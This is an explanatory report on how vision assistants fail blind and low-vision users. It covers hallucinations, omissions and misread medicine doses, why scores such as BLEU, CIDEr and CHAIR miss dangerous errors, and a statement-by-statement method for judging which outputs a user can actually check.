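# Evaluating vision systems for users who cannot check the output

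## Blind users, vision tools and the difficulty of checking the output

A vision assistant is any tool that turns camera images into words for its user, from a phone app that names objects to a chatbot that answers questions about a photograph. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use vision assistants to read letters, tell one can from another, find a dropped earbud, match a tie to a shirt or learn what is in a room. Researchers usually evaluate computer vision by reporting how often its output agrees with the judgement of people who can see the picture. This rate does not measure whether BLV users can tell a wrong answer from a right one, which many may be unable to do because they cannot see the picture.

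*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 BLV people who used an app running on OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2024. GPT-4o is a multimodal model, meaning a language model that accepts images and answers questions about them in text. The mistakes that the paper describes as subtle and hard to notice include wrong medicine dosages, such as a mix-up between 100 mg and 200 mg. A sighted person holding the bottle can catch this mistake within seconds by reading the label, but a blind person may not be able to tell the strength from the bottle's shape or the rattle of the tablets, and both figures are common on labels. If the user accepts the wrong figure, it becomes an undetected error.

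A blind user can check a vision system's reading of a medicine label by other means, if someone has set them up beforehand. The systematic review *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines* covers seven studies of aids for visually impaired patients, including labels with chips that announce a medicine's details aloud, braille-labelled containers, and 3D-printed ring clips that let people tell eye-drop bottles apart by touch. A talking label that includes the strength would expose a misread dose, but a ring clip would only confirm that this is the right bottle. Verifiability, meaning whether a particular user can check a particular statement in a particular situation, depends on the statement, what the user has to hand, and how much sight they have. Someone who can read large figures under a magnifier may catch an error that someone with no light perception cannot.

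People do ask these tools such questions. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report on the same study, describes a 72-year-old participant with no light perception who asked the app how much Tylenol to take. The researchers had told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app's information.

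An answer can also be wrong when the software has read every character correctly. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed a person who used Microsoft's app Seeing AI on a work document with the date "10/01". The app read the deadline aloud as October 1st, but it was January 10th. The user heard only a finished sentence, not the raw characters, and so had no sign that the software had guessed the date format.

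### From labels to conversation

Some of the earliest services relied on people to interpret images. VizWiz, which dates from 2010, sent a blind user's photograph and question to sighted helpers over the internet, who often answered after a delay. Be My Eyes connects users with volunteers by live video, and Aira does the same with trained, paid agents.

The first AI tools did narrower jobs. TapTapSee names the object in a photograph. KNFB Reader reads print aloud using optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text. Seeing AI is a single app that reads text, identifies colours, detects light, recognises products by barcode, and has a scene mode that produces a caption, a short description of the whole picture. Unlike a one-word label, a caption contains several claims about what is there and how the things relate, and any of them may be wrong.

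These older tools struggled particularly with medicine bottles. Granquist and colleagues, cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, found that Seeing AI and the wearable camera OrCam correctly identified 100% of words in printed material such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. A user can easily tell that a reading with most of its words missing or garbled is useless, but has much less reason to suspect one that is right except for a single digit. So as tools become more accurate, they make fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to notice.

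Vision tools that could hold a conversation reached large numbers of blind users in 2023. That year, Be My Eyes tested Be My AI, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* reports that by September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes officially released the assistant on 25 September. In *Be My Eyes*, an OpenAI customer story, the chief technology officer of Be My Eyes says GPT-4 differs from earlier models in its ability to hold a conversation and its greater analytical skill.

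In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 blind people used Be My AI, versions 6.0 to 6.3. In every interaction, the user supplies a photograph, listens to a long description and may then ask follow-up questions. The 418 interactions averaged three turns and sometimes reached 21, and the responses were typically ten times longer than the participants' input. Follow-up questions let people get the information they need. In one example from *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), also a study of Be My AI, a user hears a detailed description of eggs in a frying pan and then asks whether there are any eggshells in it. But she had to think of eggshells herself, and the answer came from the same model that had not mentioned them in its description.

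Blind users can still get human help, but it is not a complete substitute for vision tools. Alharbi and colleagues note that reaching a human assistant can take time or cost money. A panel of 32 experts convened by the American Foundation for the Blind expected BLV users to benefit especially from text recognition that runs on their own device, partly because it may feel more private than having a person read the document. Most people use both human help and vision tools. All 26 blind people whom Alharbi and colleagues interviewed in September and October 2023 used Seeing AI, 22 also used Be My Eyes, and 16 used Aira. Seven had already started using Be My AI.

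By late 2026 the field has shifted towards mainstream products and wearable cameras. Google's Gemini Live now has a mode that describes an Android phone's camera view for BLV users (Digital Matters, *Guided Vision in Gemini Live*, 2026). ScribeMe, an app with thousands of users, can give a running commentary through Meta's smart glasses; a 16-year-old used it on safari to hear which animals were nearby and how far away they were (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, 2026). Running commentary leaves less time for checking than a photograph does, since the scene may have changed before the user begins to doubt the description. Human services are still growing. Be My Eyes (2026) announced in August that customers of the phone company Tracfone could reach its trained specialists by live video.

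Envision, one of the specialist firms, announced on 5 October 2026 that it will stop developing its products on 31 December unless it finds a partner. Its app has reached nearly a million people, and the company launched AI glasses for blind users in 2020. Without a partner, its online features would wind down on a date not yet set, while a final free version would keep working offline. In Envision's *All we had, as far as we could* (2026), the founders say they had long expected consumer smart glasses to become as cheap and common as phones, and could not find enough paying users for their own software. Evaluators can expect to spend more of their time on general-purpose systems.

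### Kinds of error

Suppose a shopper with a peanut allergy asks an app to check ten jars, four of which contain peanuts. The app flags five jars: three that do contain peanuts and two that do not. Those two are false positives, reports of something that is not there. The fourth peanut jar, which the app passed over, is a false negative, a failure to report something that is there. Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that the system reports:

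- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 3/5 = 60%
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 3/4 = 75%

Each flag has a confidence, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be right, such as 0.95 for one jar and 0.6 for another. Designers choose a confidence threshold, the level an answer must reach before the user hears it. If they raise the threshold until the app flags only the two jars with the highest confidence, and both contain peanuts, precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. The app is now more accurate overall, with eight of ten jars right instead of seven, but it is more dangerous for this shopper because it fails to mention two peanut jars instead of one.

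In practice, a single description can contain both a false positive and a false negative. In *What's The Funniest AI Description You've Ever Gotten?*, on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, Kelly (2026) recalls getting the description "A cat sitting on a plate" for a picture of a dog on a baseball field. The cat is a false positive and the missing dog is a false negative. In a simpler case from the GPT-4o study, a participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould.

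A hallucination is a detail in the output for which the image gives no evidence. *Beyond Visual Perception* describes a Be My AI user who was told there was an object behind her, felt around, found nothing, and had to ask a sighted person to be sure. GPT-4o told a man setting up a braille embosser that his ink cartridges had braille labels, which they did not. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also count a misread seat number on an aeroplane as a hallucination, because the image contains no evidence for the wrong number either. Definitions may differ between studies, so they are worth checking before comparing hallucination rates.

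An omission is something visible that the user needed but the output left out. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed one person who found that Seeing AI would read the words beside a checkbox on a form without mentioning the checkbox. Every word of that output is correct, but the user does not learn that there is a box to tick.

A system abstains when it says it does not know or declines to answer. Another interviewee spent about six minutes finding the barcode on an imported soda, and Seeing AI then said it could not recognise the product. That is infuriating, but it does not give the user a false belief. In the peanut example, a silent app is worse than one that abstains, because the shopper cannot tell whether silence means "no peanuts" or "not sure". A system can also abstain for reasons other than doubt. The GPT-4o app read out one participant's letter, including salary details, but refused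 to read similar information for another.

Confidence in the technical sense is easy to confuse with a confident tone. A Be My AI tester quoted by OpenAI complained of being told "very confidently" about a menu item that did not exist. That confidence was in the wording and came with no numerical rating. Commercial vision assistants did not offer confidence ratings when Alharbi and colleagues wrote in 2024.

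### Where the complaint came from

Labelling and captioning systems have other uses, such as image search, and researchers did not develop them primarily for blind users. Much of the technology was applied to accessibility later. *AI and Accessibility* (Morris, 2020) describes how advances in computer vision led several groups to propose using the same algorithms to identify objects for blind people, although these had been trained on pictures taken by sighted people. Blind users' photographs tend to be far lower in quality, and the algorithms work less well on them. Gamage and colleagues, in a review cited by Alharbi and colleagues, also found that 82% of studies of smart assistive technology for visual access did not involve blind people.

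Meredith Ringel Morris was a researcher at Microsoft when she wrote the column, which circulated as a preprint in 2019 and appeared in *Communications of the ACM* the following June. Her main point is that many disabled people have to rely on the output of an AI system without being able to verify it. In earlier work with Haley MacLeod and others, she had found that blind people trusted computer-written captions that made little sense. In work with Elliot Salisbury and Ece Kamar, she had found that wrong output damaged blind users' understanding so much that even human help could not repair it.

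Morris drew two demands from this. One is that designers may need to reset the trade-off between precision and recall. She compares an image search engine with a blind pedestrian. A wrong label in image search adds an irrelevant picture to the results, which a sighted user can spot and skip. The same label, spoken to someone about to cross a road, may lead to an injury. A confidence threshold that suits the search engine may be quite wrong for the pedestrian, even if both use the same model. She does not say which way to move the threshold, and the peanut jar example suggests why no single rule would work, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more real hazards unannounced.

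Confidence values must also mean something to the person who receives them. A pedestrian who hears "0.72" still has to decide whether to step off the kerb. Morris called it an open challenge to turn such numbers into information people can act on. She also warned that announcing that a system has reached "human parity" on a specific task and dataset can lead people to expect the same performance everywhere.

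The experts consulted by the American Foundation for the Blind judged image generators unusable by blind people, because blind users had no way to check whether an image matched the request.

An evaluator who accepts Morris's argument has to ask what the user ends up believing and doing because of an answer, and what harm results. The woman who heard of an object behind her lost a little time and had to ask for help. The employee with the misread date could have handed in the paperwork months late. Kelly found the cat funny. Sometimes the belief itself is harmful. Blind people have begun asking AI models about their own appearance, and *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports psychologists' worry that the verdicts, which users cannot check for themselves, may contribute to depression and anxiety. A count of wrong answers does not capture these differences.

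## What accuracy figures and captioning scores count

Developers usually publish a score with a new vision model, such as the share of pictures it labelled correctly or a measure of how closely its captions resemble ones people wrote. To calculate the score, a tester runs the model on a fixed set of pictures, compares each output with the picture or with answers people have prepared, and averages the results. The common scores differ in what they compare and in which mistakes can lower them.

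### Labels and boxes

Classification accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Every picture counts once, so the figure depends on the mix of pictures in the test. If 10 of 1,000 test photographs show broken glass, a classifier that never recognises broken glass but gets everything else right has an accuracy of 99%.

A detector finds several objects in one picture, draws a box around each, and gives each box a class and a confidence. The usual score for detectors is mean average precision. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps enough with one that a person drew. Commonly, the area the two boxes share must be at least half the area they cover together. To find the average precision for one class, the tester ranks all detections of that class by confidence, goes down the list, and records the precision at each correct detection.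 The tester then averages these values over all the real objects of that class, using zero for any the detector missed.

The same calculation works for the peanut app, which flagged five jars and found three of the four that contained peanuts. Suppose its flags, from most to least confident, were right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct flag, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed jar adds nothing:

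- average precision = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69

Average precision covers every confidence threshold, but the shopper's app has one threshold already set. A high score does not show that the designers chose a good one.

Mean average precision is the average of these figures over all classes. A common test set is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs that Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) describe in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, with 80 object categories. Imagine that an update to a detector reduces its average precision on traffic lights from 0.6 to 0 and leaves the other 79 classes unchanged:

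- loss in the mean = 0.6 / 80 = 0.0075

If a detector's score for traffic lights falls by 0.6, its mean score over COCO's 80 categories falls only from 0.5 to 0.4925. A gain of 0.0076 in each of the other categories would restore the mean, although a pedestrian could no longer use the detector to find a traffic light. Plain accuracy can hide failures on a rare class even more, because it weights each class by how often it appears. Objects missing from the list of classes affect neither score. COCO's categories do not include stairs or kerbs, so a detector could get a perfect score on COCO without being able to find either.

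### Comparing a caption with what people wrote

A picture has many correct captions, so testers usually compare a machine's caption with several written by people, called reference captions. Chen and colleagues collected five for most COCO pictures from online crowd workers. They told the workers to write at least eight words, describe all the important parts of the scene, and leave out unimportant details and people's names. The instructions did not mention readers who cannot see the picture.

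BLEU is a score from machine translation. As its lead inventor Papineni (2002) explains in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, it rests on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the caption's n-grams that also appear in a reference. A repeated word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so "bottle bottle bottle" does not get full marks. Very short captions could still reach high precision by leaving most things out, and a brevity penalty b lowers their score:

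- BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)
- b = 1 if the caption is longer than the reference, and otherwise b = e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the caption and r the length of the reference

Take the reference "a white bottle of ibuprofen 200 mg tablets on a counter", which has eleven words and ten two-word sequences. If a caption is identical except that it gives the dose as 400 mg, ten of its eleven words match. The wrong number also spoils two of the ten pairs, "ibuprofen 400" and "400 mg". The lengths are equal, so b = e⁰ = 1, and with one- and two-word sequences:

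- BLEU = 1 × √(10/11 × 8/10) = √0.727 ≈ 0.85

Another caption, "a bottle of tablets on a counter", is vaguer but entirely true. All seven of its words are in the reference, as are four of its six pairs ("bottle of", "tablets on", "on a" and "a counter"):

- b = e^(1 − 11/7) = e^(−0.571) ≈ 0.565
- BLEU = 0.565 × √(7/7 × 4/6) ≈ 0.565 × 0.816 ≈ 0.46

The caption with the wrong dose scores 0.85, nearly twice as high as the true one. The brevity penalty accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the true caption would score 0.82. In the most common version of the metric, which uses sequences of up to four words, the wrong caption scores 0.70 and the true one scores 0.29.

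Other one-word mistakes in the same sentence give these results:

| Caption | Single words | Pairs | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mg instead of 200 mg | 10/11 | 8/10 | 1 | 0.85 |
| green bottle instead of white | 10/11 | 8/10 | 1 | 0.85 |
| on a table instead of a counter | 10/11 | 9/10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "a bottle of tablets on a counter" | 7/7 | 4/6 | 0.565 | 0.46 |

The wrong colour and the wrong dose get the same score, although only the wrong dose could lead someone to take half as much medicine as they meant to. The wrong surface scores slightly higher only because it comes at the end of the sentence, so it spoils one word pair instead of two. A blind person who reaches for the bottle may well notice the wrong surface but not the wrong dose, and the score doesn't reflect that difference.

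In practice, testers pool the matches from all captions in a test set and calculate one BLEU score. Chen and colleagues warn that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences, where long word sequences rarely match. Pooling makes the score steadier, but one wrong dose among thousands of captions barely changes it. The score also depends heavily on the number of references. When Chen and colleagues scored captions written by people, the four-word version of BLEU gave 0.217 with five references per picture and 0.471 with forty.

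CIDEr is a score made for captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how well a caption matches the way most people describe a picture. They gave each n-gram a weight that depends on how often it occurs in the sentence and how rare it is across the test set:

- rarity = log(number of pictures / number of pictures whose references contain the n-gram)

CIDEr is the average similarity between a caption and each of its references, based on sequences of one to four words, with rarer sequences weighted more heavily. If "kite" appears in the references for 5 of 5,000 pictures and "car" in those for 500, their rarity values are about 6.9 and 2.3. "Kite" therefore gets three times the weight of "car", even when the user is about to cross a road and needs to know about the car. Papers often report CIDEr multiplied by 100, but the result is not a percentage, and good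 systems score above 100.

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, tried to compare meaning instead of wording. Their software breaks each caption into small statements about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six: there is a girl, there is a court, the girl is young, she is standing, the court is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. The software also accepts synonyms. SPICE then combines precision, the share of the caption's statements found in the references, with recall, the share of the references' statements found in the caption:

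- SPICE = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the caption says "old" instead of "young", five of the six statements still match and the score is 0.83. If it says "boy" instead of "girl", only the two statements about the court match and the score drops to 0.33. SPICE therefore penalizes some mistakes more than others, but the penalty depends on how many statements contain the wrong word, not on how dangerous the mistake is. A wrong count is a single error, so a caption that reports three steps where there are four gets one statement wrong.

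SPICE agreed with people's opinions better than CIDEr or BLEU did. Anderson and colleagues compared the scores of 15 systems from a 2015 captioning contest, plus a set of human captions, with ratings by crowd workers. The correlation with the share of captions rated at least as good as a person's was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for four-word BLEU. BLEU's correlation with the captions' level of detail was −0.63, so systems with higher BLEU scores tended to write less detailed captions. The comparison covers only 16 entries, but a negative correlation with detail is a bad sign for a score that people use to judge descriptions for blind users.

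BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE compare a caption with reference captions and don't use the image. If a caption correctly gives an expiry date that none of the references mention, the date lowers the caption's precision as much as an invented date would.

### A score that needs no reference

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, replaced the references with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers and a caption into another list of the same length. Its training makes the lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture. The cosine similarity between the two lists measures this:

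- CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

CLIPScore compares a caption with the image instead of with captions written by people, so a true detail that no human annotator mentioned doesn't automatically count against the caption. The similarity is multiplied by 2.5 only to stretch the scale, because similarities in practice rarely go above 0.4. But the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide has to shrink about eighteenfold, which leaves a 50-pixel-high digit on a medicine label less than 3 pixels high and makes it very hard to tell 200 mg from 400 mg.

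Hessel and colleagues tested whether CLIPScore drops when a caption is wrong. For each of 32,000 pictures, they took a correct caption and a copy with one noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption in 87.2% of pairs (guessing would give 50%) and higher for the false one in about one pair in eight. CIDEr reached 82.5% with one reference caption and 90.6% with four. The test did not include wrong digits.

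Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) point out in *ContextRef* that the standard version of CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many of the long descriptions from conversational assistants would not fit. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) add that CLIPScore ignores where a picture appears, although this context matters to blind and low-vision raters.

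### Counting objects that are not there

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, measures one kind of error directly. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two forms:

- CHAIRi = number of hallucinated objects / number of objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = number of sentences with a hallucinated object / number of sentences

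Lower is better for both. Software picks out the nouns in a caption and uses a list of synonyms to match them to COCO's 80 categories, so that "player" becomes "person". It then checks whether annotators outlined each object in the picture or mentioned it in the reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because with only one, the software counted real objects as hallucinations. Annotators had outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, for example, and caption writers leave out many objects.

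"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" includes a picture of a woman talking on a mobile phone. One model described her as sitting on a bench, though there was no bench, while another mentioned only the woman and the phone. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scored 0.54. CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, was 0.33 for the first caption (one object of three) and 0 for the second. On one standard set of COCO pictures, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions included an object that was not there, depending on the model tested.

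Rohrbach and colleagues also compared five models before and after training specifically to raise their CIDEr scores. All five scored higher afterward, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose for three models, fell for one and stayed the same for one. For the TopDown model, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 while that share rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

CHAIR partly solves the problem of treating all errors alike. It separates false objects from differences in wording, so an unusual but true caption no longer scores worse than a conventional one with an imaginary bench. But it counts every invented object equally, whether a chair or a traffic light. It doesn't count errors in attributes or numbers, so the 400 mg caption and the vague one about tablets both have a CHAIR of zero.

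CHAIR is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a model makes rare but dangerous errors. A rate of 5% could consist entirely of imaginary tables or include several imaginary traffic lights. Testers can find out by listing the invented objects. Rohrbach and colleagues did this and found that furniture made up 20% to 50% of them, with dining tables the most common in nearly all the models.

CHAIR also doesn't measure whether a user could notice the error. Many of the hallucinated objects in the study suited their scenes, such as a surfboard on a beach or a table among seated people. Someone who cannot see the picture has little reason to doubt such a detail. A blind person can check for a table by touch if they are in the room, but not if they are listening to a description of a friend's photograph.

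Omissions do not affect CHAIR either. A system can get a perfect score by mentioning almost nothing, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. Even then, a missing object counts only if it is on the annotators' list. Using CHAIR on other kinds of pictures requires a list of categories made in advance, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes.

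### The 2020 claim of human parity

In October 2020, four months after Morris's column warned about the phrase "human parity", Microsoft applied the phrase to image captioning. It said that its new system's captions were in many cases more accurate than those people write, though results would not be perfect every time, and that it was adding the system to Seeing AI. *Apps can now narrate what they see in the world* (boxinli, 2020), a post on a Microsoft blog, suggested that developers could use the same technology to give blind people live captions of their surroundings.

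The claim came from nocaps, a benchmark with nearly 400 kinds of object that are rare or absent in COCO's captioned pictures. A model can learn about these objects from other labelled pictures, but not from captions. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *VIVO*, reported these results on the test set:

| Score | Microsoft's model | Human captions |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr, all pictures | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| CIDEr, familiar objects | 89.0 | 80.6 |
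| CIDEr, unfamiliar objects | 80.1 | 91.6 |
| SPICE, all pictures | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The model was 1.3 points ahead of people on CIDEr and behind on the other score. On unfamiliar objects, which the benchmark was designed to test, people were well ahead even on CIDEr. Hu and colleagues had also trained the model specifically to raise its score, a kind of training that often increased hallucination in the 2018 study. On a separate set of validation pictures, the model overtook people, who scored 87.1, only after this training raised its score from 85.3 to 88.3.

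Models had already outscored people on CIDEr by 2018. In 2015, Chen and colleagues scored human captions on COCO at the equivalent of 85.4. By 2018, the weakest of the models that Rohrbach and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 90.8 on a different selection of COCO pictures, even though 17.7% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. CIDEr measures how typical a caption is, and any one person's caption may be less typical than a machine's because people choose different words and notice different things. Vedantam and colleagues, who created CIDEr, pointed out that the most human-like caption is often not the one people like best.

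### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *VIABLE* that most tasks in assistance for blind people still rely on older measures such as BLEU and CIDEr, which they consider inadequate for open-ended answers. CLIPScore is also still used, for instance in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers descriptions of traffic scenes.

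Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR for short captions, but papers now use it on much longer descriptions. A typical test, as in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), uses 500 random COCO pictures and lets the model write up to 512 tokens about each. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) has the same limit and asks the model to describe the image in detail. A longer description has more chances to include a false object. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false object is 14% for a caption with three objects and 54% for a description with fifteen. CHAIRi would be about 5% in both cases, but if the tester treats each description as one unit, CHAIRs would almost quadruple. Some papers count sentences and others count whole captions, so a reader needs to check which unit a paper uses.

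Newer benchmarks for assistive uses go beyond single captions. Zhao and colleagues list VizWiz-LF (2024), EgoBlind (2025), and GuideDog and VisAssist (both 2026). Their own benchmark, VIABLE, tests AI models that grade answers for blind users, using video clips of outdoor walking, indoor scenes and hands at work. It divides errors into 12 types, including leaving out visible evidence and safety violations, such as a false assurance that the path ahead is clear. An evaluator who uses these categories can report dangerous errors separately from clumsy wording. But the grader must first recognise the errors, and the best AI grader in the study, GPT-5.4, identified the type of a planted error only 52.6% of the time.

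### Where the scores are useful

Developers have good reasons to keep using automatic scores. Studies with human judges are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, as Vedantam and colleagues note. Papineni describes BLEU as "cheap, fast, and good". People write the references once, and scoring each new system then takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 captions a minute on one ordinary graphics card. A developer can run such a test every night to check whether that day's changes broke something.

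The results are also repeatable. Chen and colleagues set up a server that scored everyone's captions with the same code, because different implementations of the same metric had given different results. They kept the reference captions for the test pictures private so that nobody could tailor a system to them. Under these conditions, a difference between two versions of one system is much easier to interpret than the score of either alone, as long as neither was trained to raise that score.

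An evaluator can learn more from the same tests by asking for the figures behind the average. A table of average precision for each class would show that the detector no longer detected traffic lights. Anderson and colleagues broke down SPICE scores to see which systems were best at describing colours and whether they could count. CHAIR is more informative when reported with recall, since a fall in both may only mean that the new version's captions mention fewer objects.

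Small differences may be due to chance. If 10% of 500 captions contain a false object, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. An improvement from 10% to 9% is only five fewer faulty captions. An evaluator can read all the faulty captions from both versions in an afternoon.

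## Establishing which outputs a user can check

None of the common scores measures whether a user could notice a mistake. To find out, an evaluator has to go through the output one statement at a time, because a blind person can often check some statements in seconds and others not at all. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) gives the example of a picture's background, which a user can check inside their own home but not outdoors. Colour is hard to check with the other senses. Calling a whole description or app "checkable" therefore means little.

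Explainable AI tries to show people why a model gave an answer, often by colouring the parts of a picture that influenced the answer, but this is useless to someone who cannot see the picture. Choudhury found little research to build on. Choudhury searched four major publication venues and found 147 papers that mentioned accessibility, AI and explainability, but after reading them counted only five as relevant, and added five from elsewhere.

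### A procedure for marking statements

The evaluator starts by choosing a user and a situation: how much the person can see, which tools they have, who is nearby and how well they know the place. The steps are then:

1. Split the output into statements that can each be true or false on their own. "A red can of tomato soup" contains three: the object is a can, it is red, and it holds tomato soup.
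2. Mark each statement by the easiest check open to this user: another sense, including any remaining sight; context, meaning what the user already knows; a second tool or a sighted person; or no check at all.
3. Record what the check costs in time, money, privacy and social effort.
4. List anything the user needed to know that the output left out.

A check counts only if it would give a different result if the statement were false, and only if the user can finish it before acting. Picking up a can confirms that it is a can but not that it holds soup, since a can of peaches feels much the same. Access to the original does not guarantee that the user can check the output against it. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes software that answers questions about technical documents and keeps the source PDF, but cautions that keeping the PDF does not establish that a blind reader could practically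 use it to check an answer.

Blind and low-vision testers may need separate sets of marks. A person with low vision who can read a label under a magnifier can check the output quickly, while someone with no sight needs a second tool or a helper. Sighted evaluators should not guess the marks, because they may not know what a practised blind cook can tell from the sound of a can.

### A kitchen counter and a street

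Suppose a woman with no light perception is alone at home and asks an app what is on her kitchen counter. It answers, "A white mug of coffee stands beside the kettle. To its right are a carton of oat milk with a best-before date of 14 March and an unopened jar of pesto. A knife lies near the edge."

| Statement | Easiest check | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| A mug of coffee is beside the kettle | Touch and smell | Seconds, with some risk of a burn |
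| The mug is white | Context, if all her mugs are white; otherwise a colour detector | Under a minute |
| The carton holds oat milk | Smell or taste if it is open; otherwise its barcode | Seconds, or several minutes if the barcode is hard to find |
| The date is 14 March | A second text reader or a sighted person | A minute or more; a remote helper sees her kitchen |
| The jar is unopened | Touch | Seconds |
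| The jar holds pesto | Context, if she bought it; otherwise its barcode | Seconds to minutes |
| A knife is near the edge | Careful touch | Seconds, with some risk of a cut |

An accuracy score would weight these seven statements equally. The date is among the hardest to check and one of the few that could make her ill if wrong. The description also leaves out the pesto's ingredients, which matter if she has a nut allergy.

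Later she stops at an unfamiliar crossing and hears: "You are facing a bakery with a green awning. A bicycle leans against a lamp post three metres ahead. A man is walking towards you, smiling. The pedestrian signal shows 'walk'."

| Statement | Easiest check | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bakery in front of her | Smell, or a map app | Seconds |
| The awning is green | A passer-by | A conversation with a stranger about something she may not need to know |
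| A bicycle is three metres ahead | Her white cane | Seconds, once she gets there |
| A man is walking towards her | Hearing | Seconds, unless the street is noisy |
| He is smiling | None | He has gone before she can ask anyone |
| The signal shows "walk" | An audible signal, if the crossing has one; otherwise a passer-by | A remote helper may not answer before the signal changes |

If the app had saved a photograph, a friend could confirm the smile that evening. Whether the signal is marked as checkable depends on the crossing. She can check an audible signal by ear, but at a silent crossing with nobody nearby, she has no direct way to check in time.

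Step 4 is necessary because people cannot check a statement they never heard. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Being Accurate*, had ten blind or low-vision people ask questions about a 3D computer model and then rebuild it in clay. A sighted researcher played the AI assistant and answered from a script. The answers gave participants a general impression of the object, but not enough to specify a change to it, because that required knowing about features they had not thought to ask about.

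### How blind people check

Alharbi and colleagues recruited their 26 interviewees through the National Federation of the Blind in the United States. They classed 25 as totally blind, including 12 with some light perception, and one as having low vision. Before each interview, the researchers asked for one example of output the participant felt confident about, one they were unsure of and one they doubted. Evaluators can make the same request to get real cases instead of general opinions about trust.

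Many of the interviewees had learned which outputs to doubt by trying the apps in situations where a mistake would do no harm. One used Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it named brands that the bar did not sell. Others were so used to certain misreadings that they corrected them without effort. A user can easily recognize the mistake when a text reader turns "dot com" into "dot corn", or Cheetos into "Heetos", but usually cannot tell when a digit is wrong.

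Interviewees could quickly check some outputs using other senses. One could tell canned beans from corn or tomatoes by shaking the can. Another heard an app call something "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. A third disagreed when Seeing AI called a shirt light blue, because the material felt like that of the lavender one. Users can therefore sometimes check even a shirt's colour by touch, but only if they have handled the shirt before and remember its colour.

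The interviewees arranged sighted help in advance when they needed accuracy or security, and otherwise asked whoever was around. A teacher who had never come across a vending machine in a staff room asked a colleague when Be My AI reported one, and the colleague confirmed that it was there. Checks like this also keep users from rejecting correct answers.

People also compared apps or devised their own tests. The teacher used Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor. This is a better check than reading the same label again, because the phone network does not depend on the photograph. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six blind and low-vision people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One scanned a can's barcode before asking the AI to describe the can. Another took three or four pictures from different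 angles and believed the answer if it stayed the same. But an app may make the same mistake with every picture, and two apps that agree may both be making the same mistake.

People check only some outputs. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people and identified four things that affected whether they checked an answer: its purpose, the stakes, how easy it was to check and how believable it sounded. On a food label, an allergen or expiry date justified more effort than a heating time. These considerations can conflict. For example, a user may find a description slightly suspicious but skip the check because no sighted person is available.

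### Where the checks fail

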